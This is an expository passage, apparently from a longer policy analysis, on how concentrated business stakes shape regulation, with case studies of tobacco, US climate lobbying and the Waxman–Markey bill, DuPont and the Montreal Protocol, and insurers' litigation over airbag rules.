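Article 5.3 is meant to make the industry's money less useful, not to give the public side more. Suppose that, in the contest model, the rule makes each industry dollar only a tenth as effective. When the industry has $1 billion at stake and its opponents are citizens with $200 each, it still wins all but about one fight in 500,000. Against a business with $500 million at stake, its chance of winning falls from two in three to one in six. If the model is right, a rule like this does most for a side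 that already has some resources, such as a well-funded health ministry. Its legal reach is also limited, because governments need only apply it in accordance with their national law, and the United States signed the treaty in 2004 but never ratified it.

Rotman and colleagues reported in 2022 that American tobacco companies were still lobbying in state capitols with tactics from their old internal documents, including spreading disinformation. Delays can last for years even after a regulator has the power to act, as happened with menthol. An FDA advisory committee concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from sale would benefit public health, but the agency did not propose a ban until 2022. The Biden administration repeatedly postponed a decision, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Massachusetts and California have banned menthol cigarette sales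 on their own.

Smoking has nonetheless become much less common. Government surveys found that about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998 and roughly 10% by the middle of the 2020s. The rate fell by about half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement, so the lawsuits can't have caused all of the decline. But because the rate was lower after 1998, the same yearly fall was a larger proportion of it, about 3% a year compared with less than 2% before. Higher prices, bans on smoking indoors and state programmes such as the one California funded from its tobacco tax all contributed, and the surveys alone cannot separate their effects.

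## Climate policy: fossil-fuel producers against a smaller clean-energy industry

Companies that produce and burn fossil fuels have faced business opponents in most fights over climate policy, because some firms profit when governments limit greenhouse gases. These firms include makers of wind turbines, owners of nuclear power stations and, where the alternative is coal, some sellers of natural gas. They are a smaller and less united group than the firms that lose money from the limits. Climate policy therefore gives some idea of how much business allies help a public-goods cause when they are weaker than its business opponents.

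### Who gains and who pays when emissions fall

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. Cutting emissions costs coal mines, oil companies and heavy manufacturers money now. The benefits go to everyone, most of whom live in other countries or have not been born.

The Waxman–Markey bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010, would have prevented an estimated $467 billion of climate damage worldwide (Gabbatiss 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). That is about $70 for each person alive at the time. In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, the economist Kyle Meng estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion, with greater losses in high-carbon industries. On these figures, the benefits were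 about three times the companies' losses, but a large emitter had far more reason to pay for a lobbyist than a person who stood to gain $70.

People who have not been born cannot vote, donate or hire lobbyists. A farmer in Bangladesh cannot vote in American elections or legally donate to American candidates. A foreign government can hire lobbyists in Washington, but it would pay their full cost for a small share of the benefit. In the contest model described earlier, each side's effort depends on its largest single stake, so another billion people with $70 each at stake would add nothing to the lobbying for the bill. Environmental charities speak for these people but depend on donations.

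Financial markets add to the imbalance. An oil company's share price includes the profits that investors expect it to make decades from now, so a law that would reduce its profits in 2045 costs its shareholders money today. People who would benefit from a safer climate in 2045 can't buy shares in it, so they see no similar gain today.

### Counting the lobbying

Organisations that lobby Congress must report what they lobbied on and how much they spent. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched these reports for terms such as "climate change", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 that dealt with climate. He then estimated each sector's spending on climate lobbying from the share of its reports that mentioned climate. If a fifth of the utilities' reports in a given year did, he counted a fifth of their lobbying spending that year as climate lobbying.

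Spending on climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016 came to an estimated total of more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, the fossil-fuel sector $370 million and the transport sector $252 million. Environmental organisations spent roughly $60 million, about 3% of the total. The sectors that supply or use fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry together by about ten to one.

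The larger side of the ten-to-one ratio includes utilities, transport firms and general business associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, as well as oil and coal companies. Brulle's totals imply that the fossil-fuel sector alone outspent the environmental and renewable groups by about three to one. Not everyone on the larger side opposed climate laws. Brulle warns that a company's sector does not reveal its position, citing research on 2009 and 2010 which found that utilities with many gas-fired plants lobbied for climate legislation while those with many coal plants lobbied against it.

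The reports leave out advertising, public relations and spending to cast doubt on climate science, a tactic tobacco companies had used earlier. They also leave out volunteer work, which matters more to environmental groups than to utilities.

Companies evidently spend more on climate lobbying when a law might pass. Climate lobbying never exceeded $50 million a year before 2007. It reached $362 million in 2009, when Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress and had promised a climate law, and fell sharply after Republicans won the House in 2010. Members introduced 234 climate bills in the Congress of 2013 and 2014, but lobbying kept falling, probably because a divided government was unlikely to pass any of them. Low spending when no law is likely to pass therefore does not mean that companies have stopped caring about climate policy.

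In *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) tried to sort the spending by position instead of by sector. Companies rarely state their position in lobbying reports, so the researchers guessed it from political donations. If a firm's executives gave at least 75% of their donations to Republicans, they counted its climate lobbying as opposed to climate action, and if the money went to Democrats, as supportive. Where the executives' donations gave no clear answer, they used the donations of the firm's lobbyists.

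Sorted this way, business looks much more evenly divided. Between 2001 and 2025, listed American companies filed 8,710 lobbying reports opposing climate action and 8,039 supporting it. Firms spent an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate action and $195,000 a year lobbying for it. Utilities were the second-largest spenders against climate action, after oil and gas companies, and the largest for it.

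Donations are a crude guide to a company's position, since an executive may give to Republicans because of taxes and still run a company that would profit from a climate law. Leippold and colleagues checked their method by having a language model read the reports' descriptions. More than three-quarters of the descriptions gave no clear position, but donations helped predict the position in the rest. The study also omits environmental groups and private companies. It is still good evidence that Brulle's ten-to-one ratio overstates the imbalance among businesses.

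### The Waxman–Markey bill

The bill, named after the Democratic representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, would have cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. It relied mainly on cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit. A company needs a permit for every tonne it emits. One that can cut emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to companies with higher costs.

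Permits are worth money, so it matters who gets them free. Under the bill's rule for manufacturers, an industry qualified for free permits if its energy costs exceeded 5% of the value of its output and it faced enough foreign trade (Meng 2016, *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*).

The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. In the Senate, the Democrats lost the 60 seats they needed to end debate when the Republican Scott Brown won the late Edward Kennedy's seat. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had been working on a Senate version, withdrew his support in April 2010. The Senate dropped the effort that July.

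### How lobbying affected the bill's chances

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. In 2019, Meng and his fellow economist Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of that lobbying. They first had to establish which companies would gain from the bill and which would lose. Companies' own statements about this are unreliable, so Meng and Rode used share prices and a betting market instead, as Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

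The betting exchange Intrade offered a contract that paid out if a cap-and-trade law passed by the end of 2010. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 40 cents, traders think the chance is about 40%. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion without the law and $9 billion with it. When the chance is 30%, investors should value the company at 0.7 × $10 billion + 0.3 × $9 billion, or $9.7 billion. If the chance rises to 40%, the value falls to $9.6 billion. An outsider cannot observe the $10 billion or the $9 billion, but can see that ten percentage points cost the company $100 million. Certain passage would therefore cost it ten times as much. In general,

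value with the law − value without it = change in share value ÷ change in the odds.

Actual share prices also move for many other reasons, so the estimate has to combine many days and adjust for movements in the whole market.

Only 143 people traded the betting-market contract, for a total of $190,000, so a few of them could have moved the odds. The contract also covered any cap-and-trade law, not just this bill. But Meng's 2016 study gives some reason to trust the method. Companies in industries just above the 5% energy threshold would have received free permits, and they gained 7 to 9 percentage points in value relative to those just below it. He found no such jump at other thresholds, which suggests that investors were responding to the details of this bill.

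The expected winners included General Electric and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, and the expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford. Companies with more to gain or lose spent more. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* reports that each firm's lobbying brought diminishing returns. That probably explains why many firms spent money, whereas in the simple contest model only the firm with the largest stake on each side would have.

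Companies that stood to gain from the Waxman–Markey climate bill outspent those that stood to lose, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Applied to $467 billion in climate damage, that 13-point drop gives about $60 billion, which they report as the expected social cost of the lobbying. That is roughly $86 of expected climate damage for every dollar companies spent lobbying for or against the bill. The estimate counts damage from emissions but does not subtract the cost of reducing them.

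The 13-point estimate depends heavily on a model of a lobbying contest. There was only one bill and it failed, so nobody could directly observe how much a dollar of lobbying achieved on each side. Meng and Rode used the model to infer this from the link between companies' stakes and their spending. The estimate could be wrong if companies misjudged their interests or lobbied for something other than the bill's passage or defeat. An earlier version, summarised on a page about Rode, gave a reduction of up to 12 points and a cost of $45 billion.

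The direction of the result is more believable than its exact size. McMahon reports in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the data cover only listed companies, which accounted for about 86% of the lobbying on the bill. Meng and Rode also could not be certain how much other events mattered, such as Kennedy's death, the rise of the Tea Party movement and the BP oil spill.

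### Why the winners' money achieved less

Meng and Rode told Carbon Brief that the losers might have been better at organising, at finding out how the bill would affect them, or at lobbying on related issues. They did not have the data to tell which.

The status-quo advantage probably explains part of it. The bill's supporters needed 60 senators and its opponents needed only 41, so a company that persuaded one doubtful senator to oppose the bill secured a larger share of the votes its side needed than a company that persuaded one to support it.

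Companies on the supporting side also wanted different things. One might lobby for more free permits for its own industry, which would raise its profits without making the bill more likely to pass. Some companies belonged to both a coalition supporting climate legislation and one opposing it. Brulle cites the political scientist Jacob Grumbach, who thinks that such companies preferred no law at all and joined the supporters to influence the terms in case one passed. They stopped lobbying for climate legislation once the threat of a law was gone.

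Meng and Rode suggest giving more of the free permits to the companies most likely to fight the bill. Those companies would have less to lose and would spend less against it, which raises the chance of passage in Meng and Rode's model. But the public loses the revenue from any permit the government gives away instead of selling. Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate their opposition. Meng and Rode acknowledge that the idea could be unpopular and have unintended political consequences.

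### Free riding between countries

Countries can free ride too, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and receives only part of the benefit. Many scholars have treated this as the main obstacle to climate policy. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed statistics, archives and interviews and found the evidence for this view weaker than its influence would suggest. They argue that climate politics is mainly a fight within each country between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose.

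The two explanations are often hard to tell apart. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. Senators worried about free riders would have voted this way, but so would senators who wanted to protect a coal industry at home, and they could have given the same reason.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions when they assumed that, if free riding were the problem, countries would match one another's efforts and do nothing without a treaty. Standard models imply neither. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage worldwide, of which $15 falls on one country. That country gains by making every cut that costs less than $15 a tonne, whatever others do, and by skipping those that cost between $15 and $100. It therefore has a climate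 policy while still free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *Reply*, maintain that there is still no empirical evidence for free riding.

Both explanations could be partly right. Free riding between countries may be why even committed governments do too little. Domestic conflict better explains why a single country reverses its policy, as the United States did between 2022 and 2025. Free riding between countries does not explain that reversal, because the US share of the world's climate damage hardly changed over that period. But domestic conflict also involves free riding of the kind Olson described, among the citizens who would benefit from climate policy.

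### Building the industry first

If the main obstacle is domestic, a government can try to change who has money at stake. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Jonas Meckling and colleagues recommended that governments subsidise clean industries first and penalise polluters later, once the clean industries are large enough to lobby for stricter rules.

Economists usually prefer a price on carbon because it lets each company find its cheapest way to cut emissions. According to CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?*, the 2015 paper accepted that subsidies may be less efficient but argued that they build political support. In Wilson's terms, a subsidy turns entrepreneurial politics into client politics, since a few firms gain a lot and each taxpayer pays a little.

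The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was the largest American attempt at this approach. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, factories and much else. Official estimates at the time put the credits and the law's other climate spending at roughly $370 billion over ten years. The law contained few penalties, mainly a fee on methane leaks. No Republican voted for it. Leippold and colleagues found that shares in companies that lobbied against climate action fell around the law's announcement, so investors apparently thought subsidies for clean energy would hurt those companies too.

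Much of the new factory investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and supporters hoped this would protect the law. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending energy tax credits, and four Republican senators sent a similar one in April. Congress still cut the credits heavily in the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025.

| Tax credit | After the 2025 law | Businesses with a stake in it |
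|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended on 30 September 2025 | Carmakers |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended after 2025 | Installers, many of them small |
| New wind and solar farms | Only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or the project is running by the end of 2027 | Developers and some utilities |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Kept in full for projects begun by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement | Utilities and equipment makers |
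| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised for companies that use the gas to extract more oil | Oil companies |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029 | Ethanol producers and farmers |

The credits that survived best had defenders with long-standing ties to the Republican Party, including oil companies, ethanol producers and the nuclear industry. Wind and solar developers had a lot of money at stake but lost most of what they were defending. Their allies did win some concessions. Republican senators from Iowa and Alaska helped secure the extra year for starting construction, and the Senate dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects.

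Nearly all the House Republicans who had signed the letter voted for the final law, which also contained tax cuts they wanted and helped to pay for them by ending the credits. A business stake in their districts led them to ask for changes but not to vote against their party. The test is a little unfair to Meckling's proposal, because many of the new factories were unfinished after three years and had few workers to defend them.

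Rules on emissions have fared worse than the subsidies. Congress has never capped greenhouse gases, so presidents have regulated them under the Clean Air Act, an older pollution law. A later president can undo those rules without a vote in Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based its rules on a 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. In February 2026 it repealed that finding and the greenhouse gas limits on cars and trucks. States and environmental groups sued to restore them. Congress had voted in 2025 to block California's plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars by 2035.

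One large company, Tesla, had a financial interest in keeping the car rules. It earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 by selling credits to carmakers that would otherwise have missed emissions targets in the United States and elsewhere. Tesla unsuccessfully asked the EPA to keep the 2009 endangerment finding. By then, the 2025 budget law had cut the fines for missing federal fuel-economy targets to zero, so other American carmakers had less reason to buy Tesla's credits.

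## Ozone and airbags: two rules that businesses stood to gain from

Tesla had few business allies when it asked the government to keep climate rules for cars. In two older American disputes, much more powerful businesses supported regulation. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came out in favour of an international treaty to limit them. A few years earlier State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, had taken the government to court for repealing a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in every new car.

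DuPont and State Farm stood to gain for different reasons. DuPont could sell the replacement for the product that the treaty restricted. This kind of stake depends on the rule, because few customers buy an expensive replacement while the original is still on sale. State Farm was paying for the damage that the car rule would have reduced. That kind of stake exists before anyone proposes a rule, and it grows with the harm.

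### The CFC business and its early resistance

General Motors' laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a nontoxic, inexpensive coolant for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam, the cleaning of electronic parts and, above all, aerosol cans. By the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

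In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to a 1971 estimate, losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

The industry's first response was much like the tobacco companies'. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative" (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). The chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into research and asked for a delay of two or three years while the scientists worked. DuPont warned that CFCs supported $8 billion a year in business and 200,000 American jobs, but it also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

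Consumers acted before the government did. They could easily do without aerosol sprays, and they soon cut their purchases by more than half. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and the EPA banned most of the remaining aerosol uses in 1978. This left American CFC makers with more factories than they needed. Their inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and they lost an estimated 20% of the world market. European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments had refused to follow the American ban.

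When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its rules to other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped to organise a trade association of makers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon eased anyway, because the Reagan administration disliked new regulation and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by then, but they cost more than CFCs, so it stopped paying for research on them.

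### From the ozone hole to the phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. CFC production had started growing again, and in June 1986 two DuPont scientists began testing what would happen if the growth continued. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

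That September the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont followed. In its statement, DuPont denied any immediate danger at current emission levels but argued that a worldwide limit would be prudent because science could not yet identify a safe rate of growth. It also complained that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough incentive to sell the substitutes. With the right incentives, it estimated, they could be available in volume in about five years.

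Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, while the European Community had wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998. Poorer countries got a ten-year delay, and the treaty included trade sanctions.

In March 1988 a NASA-organised panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase them out completely by 2000.

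### Why DuPont changed sides

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise the profit DuPont stood to make. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and it hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with one family of them. To illustrate with otherwise invented figures, suppose it had been selling 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne and earning a 5% margin, or $5,000. Forty tonnes of substitutes at six times the price would bring in $240,000. At the same 5% margin the profit would be $12,000, and at 15%, which is plausible for chemicals that few rivals can make, it would be $36,000. Building new factories would reduce this profit, since each substitute needed an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

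DuPont could get none of the gain while anyone could still sell CFCs at $1,000 a tonne, so it wanted a treaty with as many members as possible and sought assurances that the terms would give European producers no advantage. Refrigerator makers were unlikely to fight hard over the price of the coolant, because it was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, so the company did not back the treaty because they were about to expire, as a popular account claims. DuPont had published its main findings on substitutes in 1980 and estimated in 1986 that it was still years from large-scale production, although European officials suspected that American companies had secretly perfected them.

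Profit alone doesn't explain why DuPont came to support regulation. In 1980 it already knew of the substitutes and its CFC business was doing badly, so it had a commercial reason to ask for regulation, but it organised the opposition instead. Even in 1986 it supported a limit on emissions, not a ban, and it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA wanted ten.

Scientific evidence and legal risk may explain the timing better. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (Parson, 2003) compares the responses in these years with the scientific assessments of 1986 to 1988. If evidence drove DuPont, it should have acted soon after important findings, as it did in March 1988. Its 1986 decision fits less well, because the measurements linking chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole came a year later. DuPont had its own scientists' forecasts by 1986, but European producers could read much the same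 research and still opposed cuts.

The American companies faced a legal threat that the Europeans did not. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to harm the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not need to wait for proof. EPA officials said in 1986 that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. The head of the Alliance and one of the DuPont scientists concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. A company that expects strict rules at home should prefer a mild treaty that also binds its foreign competitors, as DuPont did. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits from people with skin cancer, but its 1986 statement does not mention them.

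Sunstein looks at the government's motives instead of the company's. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. That is about $170 of benefit for each dollar of cost. If no other country had joined, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. A projection that runs to 2165 is very uncertain, but the United States would have gained from acting alone even if the costs had been fifty times higher.

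From numbers like these, one would expect the United States to push hard for a treaty, and the dates partly support this. Budget officials in the Reagan administration fought the EPA's position until a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, later described this unexpected late controversy to the Senate. But the study came after DuPont had changed its position, so it cannot explain that change.

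The ratio also does little to explain Britain's position. British people get skin cancer too, but their government led the opposition to strict limits, under the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC makers. By 1990 ICI had seen the commercial opportunity in substitutes, and the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out. The scientific case had also become stronger, so ICI's change may not have been decisive, but we would expect this sequence if governments listened to their producers. The low American cost estimate also depended on producers, because they would have to supply affordable substitutes.

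A combination of profit and legal risk best explains the timing. DuPont knew about the substitutes for years and did nothing with them until regulation looked likely. European companies had the same evidence but not that threat, and they resisted for longer. Once DuPont expected to lose the CFC business anyway, the substitutes gave it a reason to want a worldwide rule.

In the contest model, DuPont's switch removed the largest stake from one side and added a stake to the other. Suppose DuPont would have lost $500 million from a treaty, and the next-largest opponent, perhaps an appliance maker, would have lost $50 million. If DuPont had merely dropped out, the appliance maker would still have beaten the public, whose largest single stake was a few hundred dollars. If DuPont instead expected to gain $200 million, the treaty's chance in the model would rise to four in five. CFC users were also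 numerous, and each had little to lose, so the opponents of a protective rule had the free-rider problem that its supporters usually have.

Climate policy has had no producer in DuPont's position. Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein's comparison of ozone depletion and climate change underestimates how much broader the range of activities behind climate change is. An oil company does not make a similar product that it could sell in place of oil for six times the price.

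### Why insurers wanted airbags and carmakers did not

A car insurer collects premiums in advance and then pays for injuries, so it gains if fewer people are hurt. Suppose airbags would reduce injury claims by $10 per car each year. No driver would hire a lobbyist for $10, but an insurer that covers 20 million cars would save $200 million a year. Insurance concentrates a diffuse interest, as contingency-fee lawyers did for smokers.

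Competition and state regulators eventually force insurers to pass such savings on through lower premiums, so each insurer's gain is partly temporary. State Farm is also a mutual company, owned by its policyholders.

Carmakers would have to pay for airbags. The government estimated in 1984 that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car, and the manufacturers said $800. Carmakers could pass the cost on to buyers, but they would sell fewer cars at the higher price. They would save nothing when a customer survived a crash, and they might be sued if an airbag failed to inflate, as the Foundation for Economic Education notes. The American College of Environmental Lawyers recalls that Lee Iacocca, the head of Chrysler, endorsed the idea that airbags would be better suited to executions than to safety.

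Airbags were not certain to save insurers money. The libertarian magazine Reason (1996) reported a study by three economists, which found that cars from model years 1989 to 1993 with airbags had higher injury and collision claims than cars without them. One of the economists, Steven Peterson, argued that drivers who feel protected drive more aggressively. Alternatively, people who expect to crash may choose cars with airbags. Replacing an airbag after a crash also cost about $800, which would raise collision claims even if nobody drove differently. But insurers had to decide whether to support the rule years before this evidence existed.

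### The 1977 rule and the State Farm case

The Transportation Department spent more than twenty years on the rule, known as Standard 208. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court counted about 60 official notices up to that point. The table lists the main developments.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1967 | The department requires seat belts in new cars, but few people wear them |
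| 1972 | It requires automatic protection in cars built after August 1975 |
| 1974 | Congress bans the "interlock", an interim device that stopped a car from starting until the belts were fastened |
| 1976 | A new secretary suspends the requirement, expecting the public to resist it |
| 1977 | His successor restores it, for large cars from model year 1982 and for all cars by 1984 |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration delays it and then repeals it |
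| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules that the repeal was unlawful |
| 1984 | The department brings the requirement back with an escape clause |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags specifically |

The 1977 version required "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. Manufacturers could install airbags or automatic belts, which wrap around the passenger when the door closes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car-safety regulator, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It expected 60% of new cars to have airbags.

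By 1981 the carmakers planned to comply cheaply, by putting automatic belts in about 99% of their cars. NHTSA then repealed the rule, arguing that it might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion, because owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off for good.

State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued and won, first in the appeals court in 1982 and then in the Supreme Court in June 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags before abandoning the rule, since it still believed that airbags worked. Five of them also found that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The court required the department to reconsider and to give proper reasons for whatever it decided, but did not order anyone to install anything.

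The carmakers had argued that courts should review a repeal as leniently as a decision not to regulate. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this and held that an agency must justify changing its policy. The ruling gave existing rules some of the status-quo advantage that had protected the cigarette companies in the Senate. Once adopted, a protective rule is harder to remove if somebody is willing to pay for a lawsuit.

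### The 1984 compromise and the 1991 mandate

The department's new secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a revised rule in July 1984 that required carmakers to put passive restraints in 10% of new cars from September 1986 and in all of them from September 1989. They could still use detachable belts. During the phase-in, a car that protected the driver with something other than a belt counted as one and a half cars towards the target, which encouraged companies to try airbags.

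The escape clause would cancel the requirement if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Dole considered such laws a cheap way to save lives immediately. The clause also gave carmakers a reason to campaign for the laws, and they did. Too few states passed laws that met the criteria in time, so the requirement stayed, but seat-belt use rose from 11% in 1980 to roughly 60% by the mid-1990s.

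Carmakers' attitudes to airbags changed as well. Federal purchases of cars with airbags helped start production, and in 1988 Iacocca's Chrysler announced that it would make them standard on many ordinary models. By 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one. In December 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags for both front seats in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. Carmakers were already adopting airbags when the law passed, so it probably caused only part of their spread.

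NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2000* estimated that airbags saved 6,553 lives between 1987 and 2000. The annual number grew as older cars left the road, and NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimated that frontal airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017.

The agency does not examine each crash to produce these numbers. It starts from how many people died, what restraints they had and how effective those restraints are, as Glassbrenner (2003), a NHTSA statistician, explains. In simplified form, if D people die in cars with airbags, and an airbag prevents a fraction e of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, then

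lives saved = D × e/(1 − e).

If 9,000 people died and airbags cut deaths by 10%, then 10,000 would have died without airbags, so airbags saved 1,000. This method would miss any extra crashes caused by more aggressive driving, so if Peterson was right, the official figures are too high. Those figures are also well below the 12,000 lives a year that NHTSA forecast in 1977, partly because many more people now wear seat belts and need the airbag less.

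### What the businesses contributed

Nobody can compare the two sides' total spending in these cases, because the disclosure law that made the later counts of climate lobbying possible dates from 1995. DuPont probably contributed more through its expertise than through its money. Critics of CFCs had claimed for years that industry could replace them, and industry had disagreed. When the largest producer estimated that it could supply alternatives in about five years, opponents of regulation could no longer argue that there was nothing to switch to. No environmental group could have made that estimate as convincingly. DuPont's scientists also took part in the research, and one was the only industry member of the NASA panel.

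The insurers brought persistence and the ability to sue. A plaintiff generally has to show that the government's decision harms it, and a company with millions of policies could point to its claims. A group of motorists might have been able to sue too, but it would have had more trouble paying for the case. The insurers also supplied expertise through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which they fund. Reason cites the institute's research for the finding that airbags reduce deaths in head-on crashes by 24% beyond what seat belts achieve. After the Supreme Court decision, the insurers went back to court over the 1984 rule.

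DuPont's support was less dependable. It fought regulation until 1986, and its later enthusiasm lasted as long as the rules favoured its products. A company that pays for the damage has a steadier interest, because it still has to pay claims after a new technology or a change of management.

### The rule that pays

DuPont wanted a particular version of ozone policy, just as Yandle's bootleggers wanted a particular version of the Sunday liquor ban. Several of its substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. When environmental groups proposed banning many of these too, a DuPont spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready for every use. Electronics companies were already switching to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which were better for the ozone layer but earned DuPont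 nothing.

Congress limited HCFCs in 1990 anyway and taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons, another group of substitutes, do not harm ozone, but some are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons as well.

The insurers also asked for less than the public might have wanted. When New York State challenged the 1984 rule, it argued that the government should have required airbags, non-detachable belts, or both. The insurers challenged only the escape clause, not the provision that let carmakers keep using detachable belts, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*.

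Lomasky (2010), in *Sudden Impact*, published by a think tank that opposes much regulation, points out that most of the people airbags killed were children in the front seat, often infants in rear-facing carriers close to the dashboard. The government had already noted problems with small children in 1984. An insurer is concerned with its total claims, so it can gain from a device that saves many adults but kills some children. Its support is therefore weak evidence that a particular design is the safest available.

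Seat belts saved an estimated 14,955 lives in 2017, more than five times as many as frontal airbags, and they cost much less. Insurers benefit from belt use too, but they objected to a rule under which belt laws could replace automatic protection. They went to court to remove the clause that allowed this, which had given carmakers a reason to campaign for belt laws.

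## How far spending decides policy: studies of many issues at once

Famous disputes, such as those over tobacco, climate, ozone and airbags, are a poor guide to how often the richer side wins. Journalists and historians like to write about industries that bought a scandalous delay or suffered a dramatic defeat, and seldom write about a bill that a trade association opposed and a committee ignored. The list of famous cases might look much the same whether the richer side won half of all disputes or nine-tenths of them.

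Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, point out that political scientists tend to study issues that got publicity or reached the last stages of the legislative process. Most proposals die long before that, so a study of final votes misses any effect lobbying had earlier. Researchers can avoid this problem by picking issues before knowing how they will end, preferably at random, and following all of them.

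### What each side spends

In the best-known comparison of lobbying budgets, the American political scientist Lee Drutman found that business spent $2.57 billion lobbying Congress and the executive branch in 2012, or $34 for every dollar from unions and public-interest groups, according to HuffPost's *America's Lobbying System is Broken*. He put the 1998 ratio at 22 to 1 in an article carried by SBS. Drutman also asked 60 corporate lobbyists to name the leading opposition on an issue they were working on. None named a union or a public-interest group, he writes in Good Authority's *What we get wrong about lobbying and corruption*.

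These figures show how little diffuse interests can pay for lobbying, but not how often they lose. Businesses spend much of their lobbying money opposing one another. Lobbying totals also leave out some of the opponents that companies fear most. *America's lobbying addiction*, a Brookings review of Drutman's book, argues that he overlooks the growing power of trial lawyers, investigative media and regulators. The tobacco companies, for example, lost far more money to trial lawyers and state attorneys general than to lobbyists.

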